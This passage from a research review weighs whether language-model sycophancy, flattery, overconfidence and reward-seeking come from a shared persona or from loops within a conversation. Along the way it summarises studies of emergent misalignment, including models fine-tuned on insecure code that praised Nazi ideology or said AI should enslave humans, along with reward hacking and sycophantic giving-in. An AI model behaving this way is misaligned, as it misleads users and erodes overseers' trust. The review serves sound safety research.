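The size of the fall depends on how the reinforcement works. The mutualism model with interactions of 0.2 also produces correlations of 0.5, but forcing one ability down by a standard deviation lowers the others by only 0.25 standard deviations. In this model, the weight of 1/3 overstates the effect of one ability on another because it also includes the influence in the opposite direction. A fall of any size is evidence against a pure shared cause, but we cannot predict its size from correlations.

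Individual links can also be very weak. Petrova and Burden tested 37 behaviours. If every pair of them correlated at 0.5, each partial correlation would be only 1/37, or about 0.03. Forcing one behaviour down by a standard deviation would still eventually lower each of the others by half a standard deviation, because the effect would spread through the network. An experiment that measured only the immediate effect on one other behaviour could easily miss this.

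### Four tests

Forcing one behaviour is the first of four tests that separate the explanations.

| Test | If there is only a shared cause | If there is only mutual reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Force one behaviour up or down | The others do not change | The others move in the same direction |
| Remove the trigger | The behaviours last only as long as the hidden cause | Strongly linked behaviours can keep each other going |
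| Check the order in time | Changes in one behaviour do not lead to later changes in another | Changes in one behaviour lead to later changes in another |
| Hold the latent variable fixed | The behaviours are no longer correlated | The behaviours are still correlated |

The first test works only if the intervention changes nothing except the chosen behaviour. Editing praise out of a reply meets this condition fairly well. Training a model to flatter less may not meet it, because the training could also weaken a persona that produces the other behaviours. If training lowered the latent variable in the example above by one standard deviation, all three behaviours would fall by 0.71 even if none of them affected the others.

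An intervention that acts only through the shared cause should change each behaviour in proportion to its loading on that cause. If flattery and sycophancy have equal loadings but training reduces only flattery, the training must have done something other than weaken their shared cause.

### Removing the trigger

Mutual reinforcement can produce hysteresis. Cramer, van Borkulo and colleagues (2016), in *Major Depression as a Complex Dynamic System*, simulated this with 14 symptoms of depression. They estimated the links between symptoms from interviews with 8,973 twins. At each step, a symptom's input A_i depends on which symptoms were active in the step before:

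A_i = c Σ_j W_ij X_j + S

X_j is 1 if symptom j was active and 0 otherwise. W_ij is the strength of the link, c multiplies all the links, and S is stress from outside. Symptom i then becomes active with probability 1 / (1 + exp(b_i − A_i)), where b_i is its threshold.

The researchers gradually raised the stress from −15 to 15 and lowered it again. With weak links (c = 0.8), the number of active symptoms rose and fell smoothly. With strong links (c = 2), it jumped from almost none to all 14 when the stress reached about 2, and fell back only when the stress dropped to about −4. At a stress of 0, the simulated person could therefore be healthy or severely depressed, depending on what had happened before. Shortly before each jump, successive states became more alike, which could serve as a warning.

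This simulation shows how a network with strong links can behave, but not that depression works this way. Cramer and colleagues estimated the links from differences between people, then used them to simulate changes within one person, which may follow a different pattern.

A persona can also outlast its trigger. To distinguish this from mutual reinforcement, researchers would have to remove the trigger and suppress all the behaviours for a few turns. The behaviours should then return if a persona had stayed active on its own, but not if they had been sustaining one another. A lack of hysteresis, meaning that the behaviours do not persist once the trigger is removed, would not rule out mutual reinforcement, because weak links between behaviours do not produce hysteresis.

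### The order of changes in vocabulary and reasoning

If one ability helps another, people who start with more of the first should later improve more in the second. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, looked for this pattern in 785 people aged 14 to 25. Everyone took a vocabulary test and a reasoning test that involved completing visual patterns. About a year and a half later, 566 of them took both tests again. The researchers modelled the change in each ability as:

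ΔY1 = β Y1 + γ Y2

Y1 and Y2 are the starting scores for the two abilities, and ΔY1 is the change in the first. The self-feedback β measures how this change depends on the first ability's own starting score, and the coupling γ measures how it depends on the second ability's starting score.

The study compared three models of how reasoning and vocabulary are related. In the first, a general ability accounts for both scores each time people are tested, and neither skill directly affects the other. In the second, reasoning helps vocabulary to grow, but not the reverse. In the third, called the mutualism model, each skill helps the other to grow.

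The mutualism model fitted the data far better than the other two. Its chi-square statistic, which measures the mismatch between model and data, was 0.13, compared with 26.3 for the one-way model and 30.1 for the general-ability model. It was the most complex of the three, but it remained the best after a penalty for complexity. Both coupling effects were positive, with a standardised effect of 0.20 for starting vocabulary on gains in reasoning and 0.14 for starting reasoning on gains in vocabulary.

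This is better evidence for mutual reinforcement than a correlation between scores from a single occasion, but positive coupling can arise without any causal effect. Suppose the two tests measure the same unchanging ability with loadings of 0.71, and that luck accounts for the rest of each score. Someone who was unlucky on the reasoning test will probably do better next time, and a high vocabulary score is a sign that the person was unlucky. The best prediction of the change in reasoning is then:

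ΔY1 = −0.67 Y1 + 0.33 Y2

The coupling is positive even though neither skill affects the other. Kievit and colleagues' general-ability model already allows for luck, and it fitted worse, so a hidden cause this simple probably does not explain their results. A more complicated hidden cause still could, such as one that affects vocabulary early and reasoning later. Vocabulary would then predict gains in reasoning without contributing to them.

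The study used only two tests, given on only two occasions. The changes in the two abilities also remained positively correlated after adjusting for the coupling, which is consistent with unmeasured abilities driving both. Kievit and colleagues think a general factor and mutualism probably operate together.

Researchers who study language models can avoid some of these problems. They can restart a conversation many times from the same point, which averages out random variation. They can also change an early reply and see what follows, which combines the test of order with the test of forcing one behaviour.

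### Holding the latent variable fixed

In the one-factor model, the correlation between two behaviours should disappear among cases with the same value of η. Statisticians call this local independence. To test for it, researchers need to know each case's value of η, which they can get wrong in three ways.

One way to control for a hidden cause is to use another behaviour as a stand-in for it. In the example with three behaviours, controlling for overconfidence reduces the correlation between sycophancy and flattery only from 0.5 to 1/3, even if a single hidden cause produces all of it. Waldorp and Marsman prove that the one-factor model always leaves such partial correlations, meaning correlations that remain after controlling for the other behaviours. They vanish only as the number of behaviours approaches infinity, when the other behaviours together determine the hidden cause exactly.

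The test is circular if researchers estimate η from the same scores whose correlations they want to explain. Kruis and Maris proved that one can always construct a latent variable that makes the behaviours in an Ising network independent, even if the behaviours cause one another.

The third mistake is to ignore error in the measurement of η. For language models, one could measure η separately through a persona direction in the activations, before the model starts its reply. Suppose this measure correlates at 0.8 with the true hidden cause. After accounting for it, sycophancy and flattery would still correlate at:

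(0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8²) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.8²) ≈ 0.26

A remaining correlation may therefore come from a poor measure of the persona rather than from an effect of one behaviour on another. Steering the activations to a chosen value would be more informative than measuring them, if the steering acted on the right variable. *The Gaussian Graphical Model in Cross-sectional and Time-series Data* also describes residual network models, in which a latent variable accounts for some of the correlation between behaviours and direct links between them can account for the rest.

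### A shared cause with feedback

Guyon, Falissard and Kop (2017), in *Modeling Psychological Attributes in Psychology*, argue that latent variables and networks are complementary, and they favour models that combine them. Van der Maas and colleagues also proposed a unified model of intelligence in which some abilities are more central than others and some of the feedback passes through the environment. To illustrate this feedback, they use the economist William Dickens's example of a child who is good at basketball, gets better training, and so becomes better still.

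For a chatbot, the simplest mixed model is a persona that produces several behaviours, which then strengthen the persona in the next turn. Let p_t be the strength of the persona at turn t, measured from its usual level. Each behaviour has strength λ_i p_t, and the behaviours feed back into the persona with weights w_i:

p_{t+1} = Σ w_i λ_i p_t = g p_t

The feedback g is the fraction of a change in the persona's strength that remains one turn later. If a user's excited message raises the strength by 1, an increase of g^t remains after t turns.

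| Feedback g | After one turn | After two turns | After three turns | Total effect of the same push every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | Approaches 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | Approaches 20 |

The last column is the sum of what remains of each push, and this total approaches 1/(1 − g). With g at 0.95, a single push takes 14 turns to fall below half its strength. In a short conversation, this slow decay could look like hysteresis. If g is below 1, however, the persona eventually returns to its usual level, whereas Cramer and colleagues' strongly linked network could stay in either of two states at the same level of stress. If g is above 1, even a small push grows until something outside this simple equation limits it.

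The mixed model can pass the test of local independence, because the behaviours within a turn are correlated only through the persona. Intervening on one behaviour would reveal the feedback, but only in later turns. If an experimenter removed the flattery from a reply, the sycophancy in that reply would stay the same, but it would fall in the next reply.

Suppressing one behaviour throughout a conversation would also make the persona fade faster. If three behaviours contributed equally to a feedback g of 0.95, removing one would reduce g to 0.63. Three turns after a push, 0.25 of the push would remain instead of 0.86.

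## The case for a shared cause: personas inside the model

The argument that a persona is the shared cause starts with pretraining, the first of the two training stages described in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). In pretraining, a model learns to predict text such as books, news articles and forum posts. People wrote this text or appear in it, so a model predicts it better if it represents who is speaking and what that person is like. To continue a speech by Barack Obama, for example, a model needs some representation of his views and style. It therefore learns to imitate a wide range of real and fictional characters.

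In the second stage, developers train the model on conversations between a user and an AI assistant. Marks and colleagues argue that this training selects a character the model can already imitate, which they call the Assistant, and refines its traits.

A character's traits come together because they occur together in the pretraining text. In novels, a courtier who praises the king extravagantly usually agrees with the king's bad plans too. If developers rewarded praise and this made the Assistant more like a courtier, the model would also agree more, even if no training example involved agreement.

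### Training examples as evidence

Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about the Assistant's character. If a malicious person would be more likely than a helpful one to give a certain reply, training on that reply makes the Assistant more malicious. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, gives a simple version of this:

new odds = old odds × P(reply | malicious) / P(reply | helpful)

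Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious start at 1 to 1,000, and a malicious programmer is twice as likely as a helpful one to write a given piece of insecure code. Ten such examples multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so a malicious Assistant becomes about as likely as a helpful one. If the user had asked for insecure code, both programmers would write it, and the odds would stay at 1 to 1,000. Fine-tuning seems to work similarly, though it does not carry out this exact calculation. When developers add a request for insecure code to the training prompts, a form of inoculation prompting, the model no longer becomes broadly misaligned.

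The account also covers changes that don't involve malice. Marks and colleagues cite a model that was trained on archaic bird names and then gave 38 as the number of US states. A 19th-century writer might use those names and also give that number.

Some behaviour does not look like any character's. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said that this was incorrect, then that it was correct. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model tried and failed to portray a consistent character. This may be right, but it makes the persona account harder to refute, since any strange behaviour could be explained as a poor portrayal. Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the account explains.

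### Insecure code

The best-known evidence for the account is emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered only with code that had a security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or stated that AI should enslave humans. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. However, the rate depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the fine-tuned GPT-4o's rate was only 6% on a broader set of 48 questions.

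A feedback loop within a conversation cannot explain this result, because each test question starts a new conversation. The model has not yet written any insecure code there that could influence its answer, and no user has reacted to any. The link between the code and the other answers must be in the weights.

Three comparisons suggest that the link involves the apparent intent behind the code. Betley and colleagues found no similar misalignment after training on secure code, or on the same insecure code when users had requested it for reasons such as teaching. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but they did not become broadly misaligned either.

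Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model, which has had only pretraining. It too became misaligned, so assistant training is not necessary for the effect. This fits the idea that the relevant characters come from pretraining. But the base model answered every question with code, so the researchers had to embed their questions in a programming task. It is hard to say whether a program that displays "join my cult" is evidence of a broad change in character or just more bad code.

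The comparison with requested code does not always give the same result. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a smaller open model, on both versions. The copies trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, which is the opposite of what the persona account predicts. In a finer measurement, Nadaf calculated how the first training step would change the probability of misaligned answers. The plain version raised it more in 69% of cases, as the persona account predicts, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect that the two versions had in common.

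*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports that the effect is brittle and may partly reflect superficial properties of the training data. During training, the model's internal representations drifted back and forth regardless of whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

Betley and colleagues do not establish the cause. One hypothesis they mention is that the same internal features drive many harmful behaviours. Training that strengthens a feature for one behaviour would then strengthen the others too.

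### The toxic persona feature

Researchers at OpenAI looked for such features in GPT-4o. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations h as a sum of a few directions from a large fixed set:

h ≈ Σ a_i d_i

Each direction d_i is a feature, and a_i is how active it is. Nearly all the a_i are zero at any moment, which often makes it possible to work out what a feature represents from the text that activates it. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on pretraining text, because they expected the important concepts to form there. They then searched its 2.1 million features in four steps:

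1. Measure each feature's average activity on 44 test questions, before and after fine-tuning on incorrect answers.
2. Keep the 1,000 features whose activity rose most.
3. Steer the original GPT-4o with each one, and keep the ten that produce the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
4. Read the texts that activate these ten most strongly.

The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment was most active on the speech of morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". It was also active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that told the model to play a character. Adding the feature to GPT-4o's activations made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from those of misaligned copies suppressed their misalignment. The change in the feature's activity also distinguished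 every misaligned copy from every aligned one.

Misalignment was easy to reverse. After Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, its misalignment score was 0.1%. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5%. If fine-tuning had taught the model many separate bad habits, correct health advice should not have removed those unrelated to health so quickly. On a wider range of tests, though, some behaviours did not fully return to their original levels.

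Reinforcement learning produced misalignment too. When Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, the model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT". A reward is a single number and carries little information about what kind of character the model should adopt, so Wang and colleagues take the result to suggest that the model already represented such a character.

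But the toxic persona does not control every kind of misbehaviour. Steering with it made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it state more falsehoods. Steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase falsehoods. Models trained on obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, while those trained on subtly wrong advice tended to activate a feature for understatement. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern produced by any single feature. The toxic persona is therefore an unlikely cause of sycophancy or overconfidence, which involve stating falsehoods more than recommending crimes.

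### The convergent direction

If one persona lies behind emergent misalignment, models that became misaligned through different training data should have changed in the same way internally. Soligo and colleagues tested this in 2025. They subtracted a misaligned model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers. As Wang and colleagues describe, adding the resulting direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing the direction from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. To remove a direction v of length 1, researchers subtract the part of the activations that lies along it:

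h → h − (h · v) v

Soligo and colleagues called the direction convergent because different training data led to nearly the same one, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that this agreement depends on the choice of data. The bad medical, financial and sporting advice in such studies all takes the form of a user asking for advice. Li and colleagues compared directions from more varied data:

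| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular artistic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

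Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. The convergent direction therefore seems partly specific to conversations where people ask for advice or opinions.

Separately fine-tuned models may still share some internal mechanisms. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looks for them in attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The models had three important heads in the same places, and these heads' activations in one model could partly replace those in another.

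Li and colleagues also question whether fine-tuning changes the model's persona at all. Before fine-tuning, they measured the distance between each of 822 test prompts and the training prompts in the model's activations. Prompts nearer the training prompts tended to get more malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. A model simply instructed to be evil showed no such pattern. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a wholesale switch to an evil persona.

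A defender of the persona explanation could reply that the model learns that the Assistant is malicious and also in which situations. Betley and colleagues found that misalignment was strongest when the test question had a format similar to the training data. But a persona that appears mainly in familiar settings explains less about why behaviours occur together across very different settings.

### Villains in the pretraining text

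*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated OpenAI's search in four open models. The researchers fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, after which the models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. They then chose 126 features that had become more active and looked relevant, such as features for manipulation or sarcasm, and used them to steer the original models.

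One feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. This feature is normally active on requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. Only 25 of the 126 features produced emergent misalignment, but randomly chosen features from the same pool almost never did, so the effect did not come just from disturbing the activations.

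A feature that can produce misalignment may not be what produced it during fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, subtracting the feature that was best at producing misalignment did not reliably realign the fine-tuned models. Subtracting other features worked better, and subtracting one of them reduced misalignment in Gemma 2 to about 1%.

To find out where the features came from, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web pages by how strongly they activated each one. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces, which fits the idea that the model learned these characters from its pretraining text. The evidence is indirect, though. The models' training data is secret, so the researchers used a public collection of similar pages, and a page can activate a feature without having helped to create it.

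Fine-tuning on the pages themselves did not reliably make models misaligned. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, and almost a third of that model's answers were incoherent. Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time after training on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote using the pages as inspiration. With the same settings, the rate was 4.0% for questions and answers inspired by random pages. Both the villainous content and its presentation as an assistant's reply mattered. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant role.

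### Persona vectors

The searches for features started from a change in behaviour and looked for its cause. Researchers can also start from a named trait, such as sycophancy, and extract a persona vector for it. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and later papers reuse it. The procedure, as Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe it, has four steps:

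1. Write five pairs of instructions, one of each pair to bring out the trait and the other to suppress it.
2. Have the model answer 20 questions under each instruction, which gives 200 answers.
3. Have a second model score the answers, and discard those that are incoherent or do not follow the instruction.
4. Average the activations over the words of each answer, then over the answers of each kind, and subtract one average from the other.

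Researchers then steer with the resulting vector to check that it changes the trait.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues used the method to study when personas form. They chose OLMo-3, an open model with published copies from many points in pretraining. These early copies cannot follow instructions, so they described a character named Alex and asked how Alex would act in a situation. They looked for vectors for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous.

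Usable vectors, including one for sycophancy, appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed sooner, since earlier checkpoints of the model could not write well enough for the test. Vectors from early in pretraining also steered the finished assistant towards the same traits, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. This is good evidence that assistant training uses representations of these traits that already formed during pretraining.

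It is weaker evidence that the traits share a cause. Each vector represents one trait, and the traits developed at different rates. Evil reached its full effect early, while humour had barely developed by the end of pretraining. Malice, sycophancy and false claims could have separate internal causes that all arise during pretraining.

Izawa and colleagues found that the same three attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B contributed most to the persona vectors for all six traits they studied, which included evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Llama-3.1-8B also had three heads that contributed most to all six. But the traits also included humour and chronic helplessness, which have no obvious tendency to occur with evil, so traits that use the same heads need not appear together.

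Research methods may also make personas look more important than they are. Marks and colleagues point out that representations from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those that form in later training. Researchers would then find the pretraining representations more often, even if the later ones mattered just as much.

### Do agreeable characters work the same way?

Most of these experiments concern villainous personas, but the persona that might explain the houseplant conversation is eager to please. A model could have a villainous persona that produces many kinds of harm and still learn flattery, agreement and overconfidence separately.

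Some evidence helps bridge this gap. In the EMERGE benchmark, fine-tuning on harmful data also made models more sycophantic in some ways. More directly, *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering a model towards an ordinary character changes its sycophancy, using existing vectors for roles such as Skeptic, Judge and Peacekeeper. Each vector is the difference between the model's activations when it plays the role and when it acts as its usual self, and was made without any data on sycophancy.

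The test questions gave a user's philosophical opinion and offered two answers, one of which matched it. Kelkar and colleagues measured sycophancy as:

log P(matching answer) − log P(other answer)

Steering towards the Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge personas lowered the sycophancy score in both models tested, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. The average reduction was 68% of that produced by a purpose-built sycophancy vector in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. A general character can therefore affect sycophancy, as the persona account predicts.

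Other results fit the account less well. Steering Gemma towards Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator did not reliably make it more sycophantic. The results for Qwen are harder to interpret, partly because it already chose the matching answer 84% of the time. Random vectors also made Qwen less sycophantic, so some of the 98% may come from disturbing the model rather than from the characters. Steering towards Scientist and Contrarian made Gemma less sycophantic, but Qwen became less sycophantic when steered away from them.

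The role vectors were also almost at right angles to the purpose-built sycophancy vector, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.17. They may reduce sycophancy through a different mechanism, although such directions can still affect the same process later in the network. Experiments on whether sycophancy and flattery share a direction address a narrower question.

Kelkar and colleagues cite another study in which more agreeable personas were more sycophantic, with a correlation of up to 0.87. But agreement is only one of the four behaviours. A direct test would steer a model towards an eager-to-please character and measure whether flattery, overconfidence and reward-seeking all increased along with agreement. Kelkar and colleagues did not measure those other three behaviours.

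### Persona-model collapse

Emergent misalignment might also come from damage to the model's ability to portray characters. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) tested this in four model families by comparing the original models with copies trained on secure and insecure code. Each model played 100 different people and answered 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times each.

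Training on insecure code made the characters' answers more extreme. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The characters also became less consistent. Costa and Vicente's measure of consistency, which falls as repeated answers to the same question vary more, dropped by an average of 75% after insecure code, but also by 60% after secure code, so most of the inconsistency comes from fine-tuning in general. The extreme answers are better evidence of a change specific to harmful data.

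A general loss of ability is unlikely to explain this, since scores on a broad knowledge test did not fall detectably. Costa and Vicente also compared Qwen3-235B's activations for 1,000 personas. The activations varied along fewer dimensions after training on insecure code than in the original model or the copy trained on secure code. The model seems to have become worse at telling characters apart.

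Costa and Vicente propose that this collapse happens alongside persona selection. Both would be shared causes, but their effects would differ. If fine-tuning only selects a villain, the model should play the villain consistently and still be able to play other characters well. If it damages the mechanisms behind all personas, several behaviours could get worse together without belonging to any one character.

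### Cause or summary

A direction in a model's activations could summarise many behaviours without causing them, just as a statistical factor can. Steering partly addresses this objection, because adding the toxic persona feature changes what the model does. But steering a finished model does not show that fine-tuning works through the same direction, and blocking the direction during fine-tuning is a better test of that.

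Nadaf extracted persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model wrote an answer under a neutral instruction, then read it twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected who the model represented as speaking. Nadaf extracted a set of four directions in each of four subject areas, including code. The sets overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.0008 for random directions.

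Nadaf then removed these persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

This is strong evidence that the directions are more than a summary, at least in this model. It does not establish that they are a shared cause, because removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, which was giving bad advice. The broad misalignment may have disappeared only for that reason. The evidence would be clearer if the model had learned to give bad advice without becoming broadly misaligned. There were also several directions, so even if they act together, they are not the single variable in the simplest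 shared-cause explanation.

Another of Nadaf's experiments supports the idea that models draw conclusions about character. Nadaf found that spreading the same number of bad examples over four subjects instead of one produced more broad misalignment, and more than combining separately trained models did. Someone who gives bad advice on four subjects is more likely to be malicious than someone who gives it on only one and may simply be ignorant. If broad misalignment were just a side effect of learning each narrow task, spreading the examples out should not have increased it.

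### Uncertainty collapse

*Uncertainty Collapse in Post-Trained Language Models* (Phan, 2026) proposes a shared cause other than a persona. It suggests that sycophancy, confident fabrication and reward hacking are all responses to uncertainty. Assistant training may penalise hesitant answers, so an uncertain model commits to a fluent answer without good grounds for it. In this account, which of the three faults appears depends on what the model is uncertain about.

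Phan predicts that when this happens, the model will have low token entropy but high semantic entropy. Both are measures of uncertainty. Token entropy is low when the model strongly favours one next word, and semantic entropy is high when its answers to the same question vary in meaning. A model that invents a scientific study might describe it fluently, with low token entropy, but invent a different study on every attempt. If it knew of a real study, both entropies would be low.

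The proposal fits invented facts better than the houseplant conversation. There, the model is certain that a firm cannot profit by selling every box at a loss, so the uncertainty would have to be about something else, such as how to respond to an enthusiastic user. Phan lists twelve predictions and what would refute each, but acknowledges that the core ones are untested. The proposal also includes a loop in which each confident phrase makes further ones more likely.

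## The case for mutual reinforcement: loops within a conversation

A language model generates each reply from the conversation transcript, with no separate memory of earlier turns. The transcript includes the model's own earlier replies, so they influence the next one just as the user's messages do.

In the houseplant conversation, the model's early praise and endorsement make a later warning about the costs less likely, because people in the text that models learn from seldom contradict themselves abruptly. If the model had pointed out the loss on each box in its first reply, consistency would make it more likely to repeat the warning. The same mechanism can sustain either sycophancy or honesty, depending on how the conversation starts.

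This loop needs no change to the weights and no reaction from the user, although retraining and users can add loops of their own.

### Twelve possible links

Each of the four behaviours could influence the other three, which gives twelve links.

| From | To | Proposed reason | Tested within a conversation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Sycophancy | Correcting users after praising their judgement would be inconsistent | No |
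| Flattery | Overconfidence | A gifted founder should have good odds of success | No |
| Flattery | Reward-seeking | Warm replies suggest that approval matters most here | No |
| Sycophancy | Flattery | If the plan is good, its creator deserves praise | No |
| Sycophancy | Overconfidence | The model defends a claim more firmly once it has endorsed it | Partly |
| Sycophancy | Reward-seeking | Giving way to the user suggests that the user is the grader | No |
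| Overconfidence | Sycophancy | A claim stated at 95% is awkward to withdraw | Only through a correlation |
| Overconfidence | Flattery | Near-certain success makes high praise seem deserved | No |
| Overconfidence | Reward-seeking | After promising a result, the model has more reason to appear to deliver it | No |
| Reward-seeking | Flattery | Praise tends to earn high ratings | No |
| Reward-seeking | Sycophancy | Agreement tends to earn high ratings | No |
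| Reward-seeking | Overconfidence | Confident answers tend to earn high ratings | No |

Most of these links are only plausible so far. There is much more evidence that a behaviour can reinforce itself, as when one endorsement leads to another. But self-reinforcement only makes each behaviour last longer. Mutual reinforcement can explain why different behaviours occur together only if at least some of the twelve links are real.

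### Commitment to an earlier answer

The best evidence on any of the twelve links concerns a claim the model has already made. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and asked for a final answer. The model's first answer was visible to it in half of the conditions and was replaced with "xx" in the other half.

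The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, measured from the probabilities the model assigned to the two options. When the advice was blank and so gave the model no new information, its confidence was still 0.21 too high if it could see its answer, but almost exactly right if the answer was hidden.

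Two further experiments narrow down the cause. The effect disappeared when the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from a different model. In the other experiment, the researchers gave the model a very easy task, saying which of two numbers was even, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model corrected the error 74.5% of the time, so it was not simply copying.

This comes close to testing the link from sycophancy to overconfidence, but no user had expressed a belief and most of the first answers were correct. The model also changed its answer less often when its initial confidence was higher, which fits the link from overconfidence to sycophancy. However, the researchers did not manipulate that confidence; they only measured it.

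A model can abandon its earlier answer when contradicted. When the advice disagreed with the model's visible answer, the model switched 39.2% of the time. The researchers estimate that the advice alone lowered its confidence about twice as much as Bayes' rule would justify. Seeing its own answer more than offset this, so its final confidence in that answer was still slightly too high on average. A sycophantic loop may therefore weaken when the user stops agreeing. If the houseplant user began to doubt the plan, the model might stop endorsing it, though its earlier replies would still make it more likely to continue.

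### Mistakes that repeat themselves

In *Pigeonholing* (2026), Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues inserted answers into transcripts as if the model had given them. In one test, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had to answer yes or no to 56 controversial questions, such as whether employers should be allowed to track their staff. When the transcript contained no earlier stance, the models departed from their usual side less than 5% of the time. This rose to 18% when the user supported the opposite side, and to 28% when the transcript showed the model itself supporting it.

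Wrong answers had a similar effect. On 43 problems about shapes, the three models' accuracy fell by 37% on average when the transcript contained a wrong answer from the model, and by 39% when the user suggested one. In three small open models, one inserted mistake lowered accuracy by 10% to 42% across six benchmarks, and five mistakes lowered it by 24% to 62%.

Repeated mistakes also made the models' answers more uniform. Nam and colleagues asked seven open models the same four-option science questions 50 times each. When the conversation already contained ten copies of a wrong answer, Gemma 2 9B gave the same answer on every attempt. Across the seven models, 75% to 99% of wrong answers then matched the inserted one, compared with about a third if the models had picked among the wrong options at random. Answering more consistently but less accurately resembles overconfidence, although the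 researchers did not ask the models how certain they were.

These transcripts exaggerate what happens in ordinary use. The researchers chose the mistakes, often at random, and repeated them word for word while the user just asked the question again. The experiment also doesn't show that a mistake makes a model more flattering, only that it leads to more mistakes of the same kind.

If commitment works in both directions, a correct first answer should protect a model against later pressure. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) provide a rough test of this in *Talked Out of the Truth*. They took questions about images that each of five models had answered correctly without pressure, then suggested a wrong answer, either with the question or in a second turn after the model had answered.

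| Model | Accepted the wrong answer in a single turn | Accepted it after answering first |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 36.9% | 10.8% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43.4% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.0% | 23.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 51.2% |

Only Grok became much more resistant. Claude and Gemini gave in more often when they had already given the right answer. The second turn also asked the model to reconsider, which added pressure, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the earlier answer. But it does show that having already given the right answer often doesn't keep a model from giving in when a user objects.

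What a model writes early in a reply can also influence the rest of that reply. When Islam and colleagues replaced a model's sycophantic reasoning on mathematical problems with the reasoning it had produced without pressure, 79.2% of its sycophantic answers became correct. The effect is large, but the restored reasoning already pointed to the right answer.

### Sycophancy in later turns

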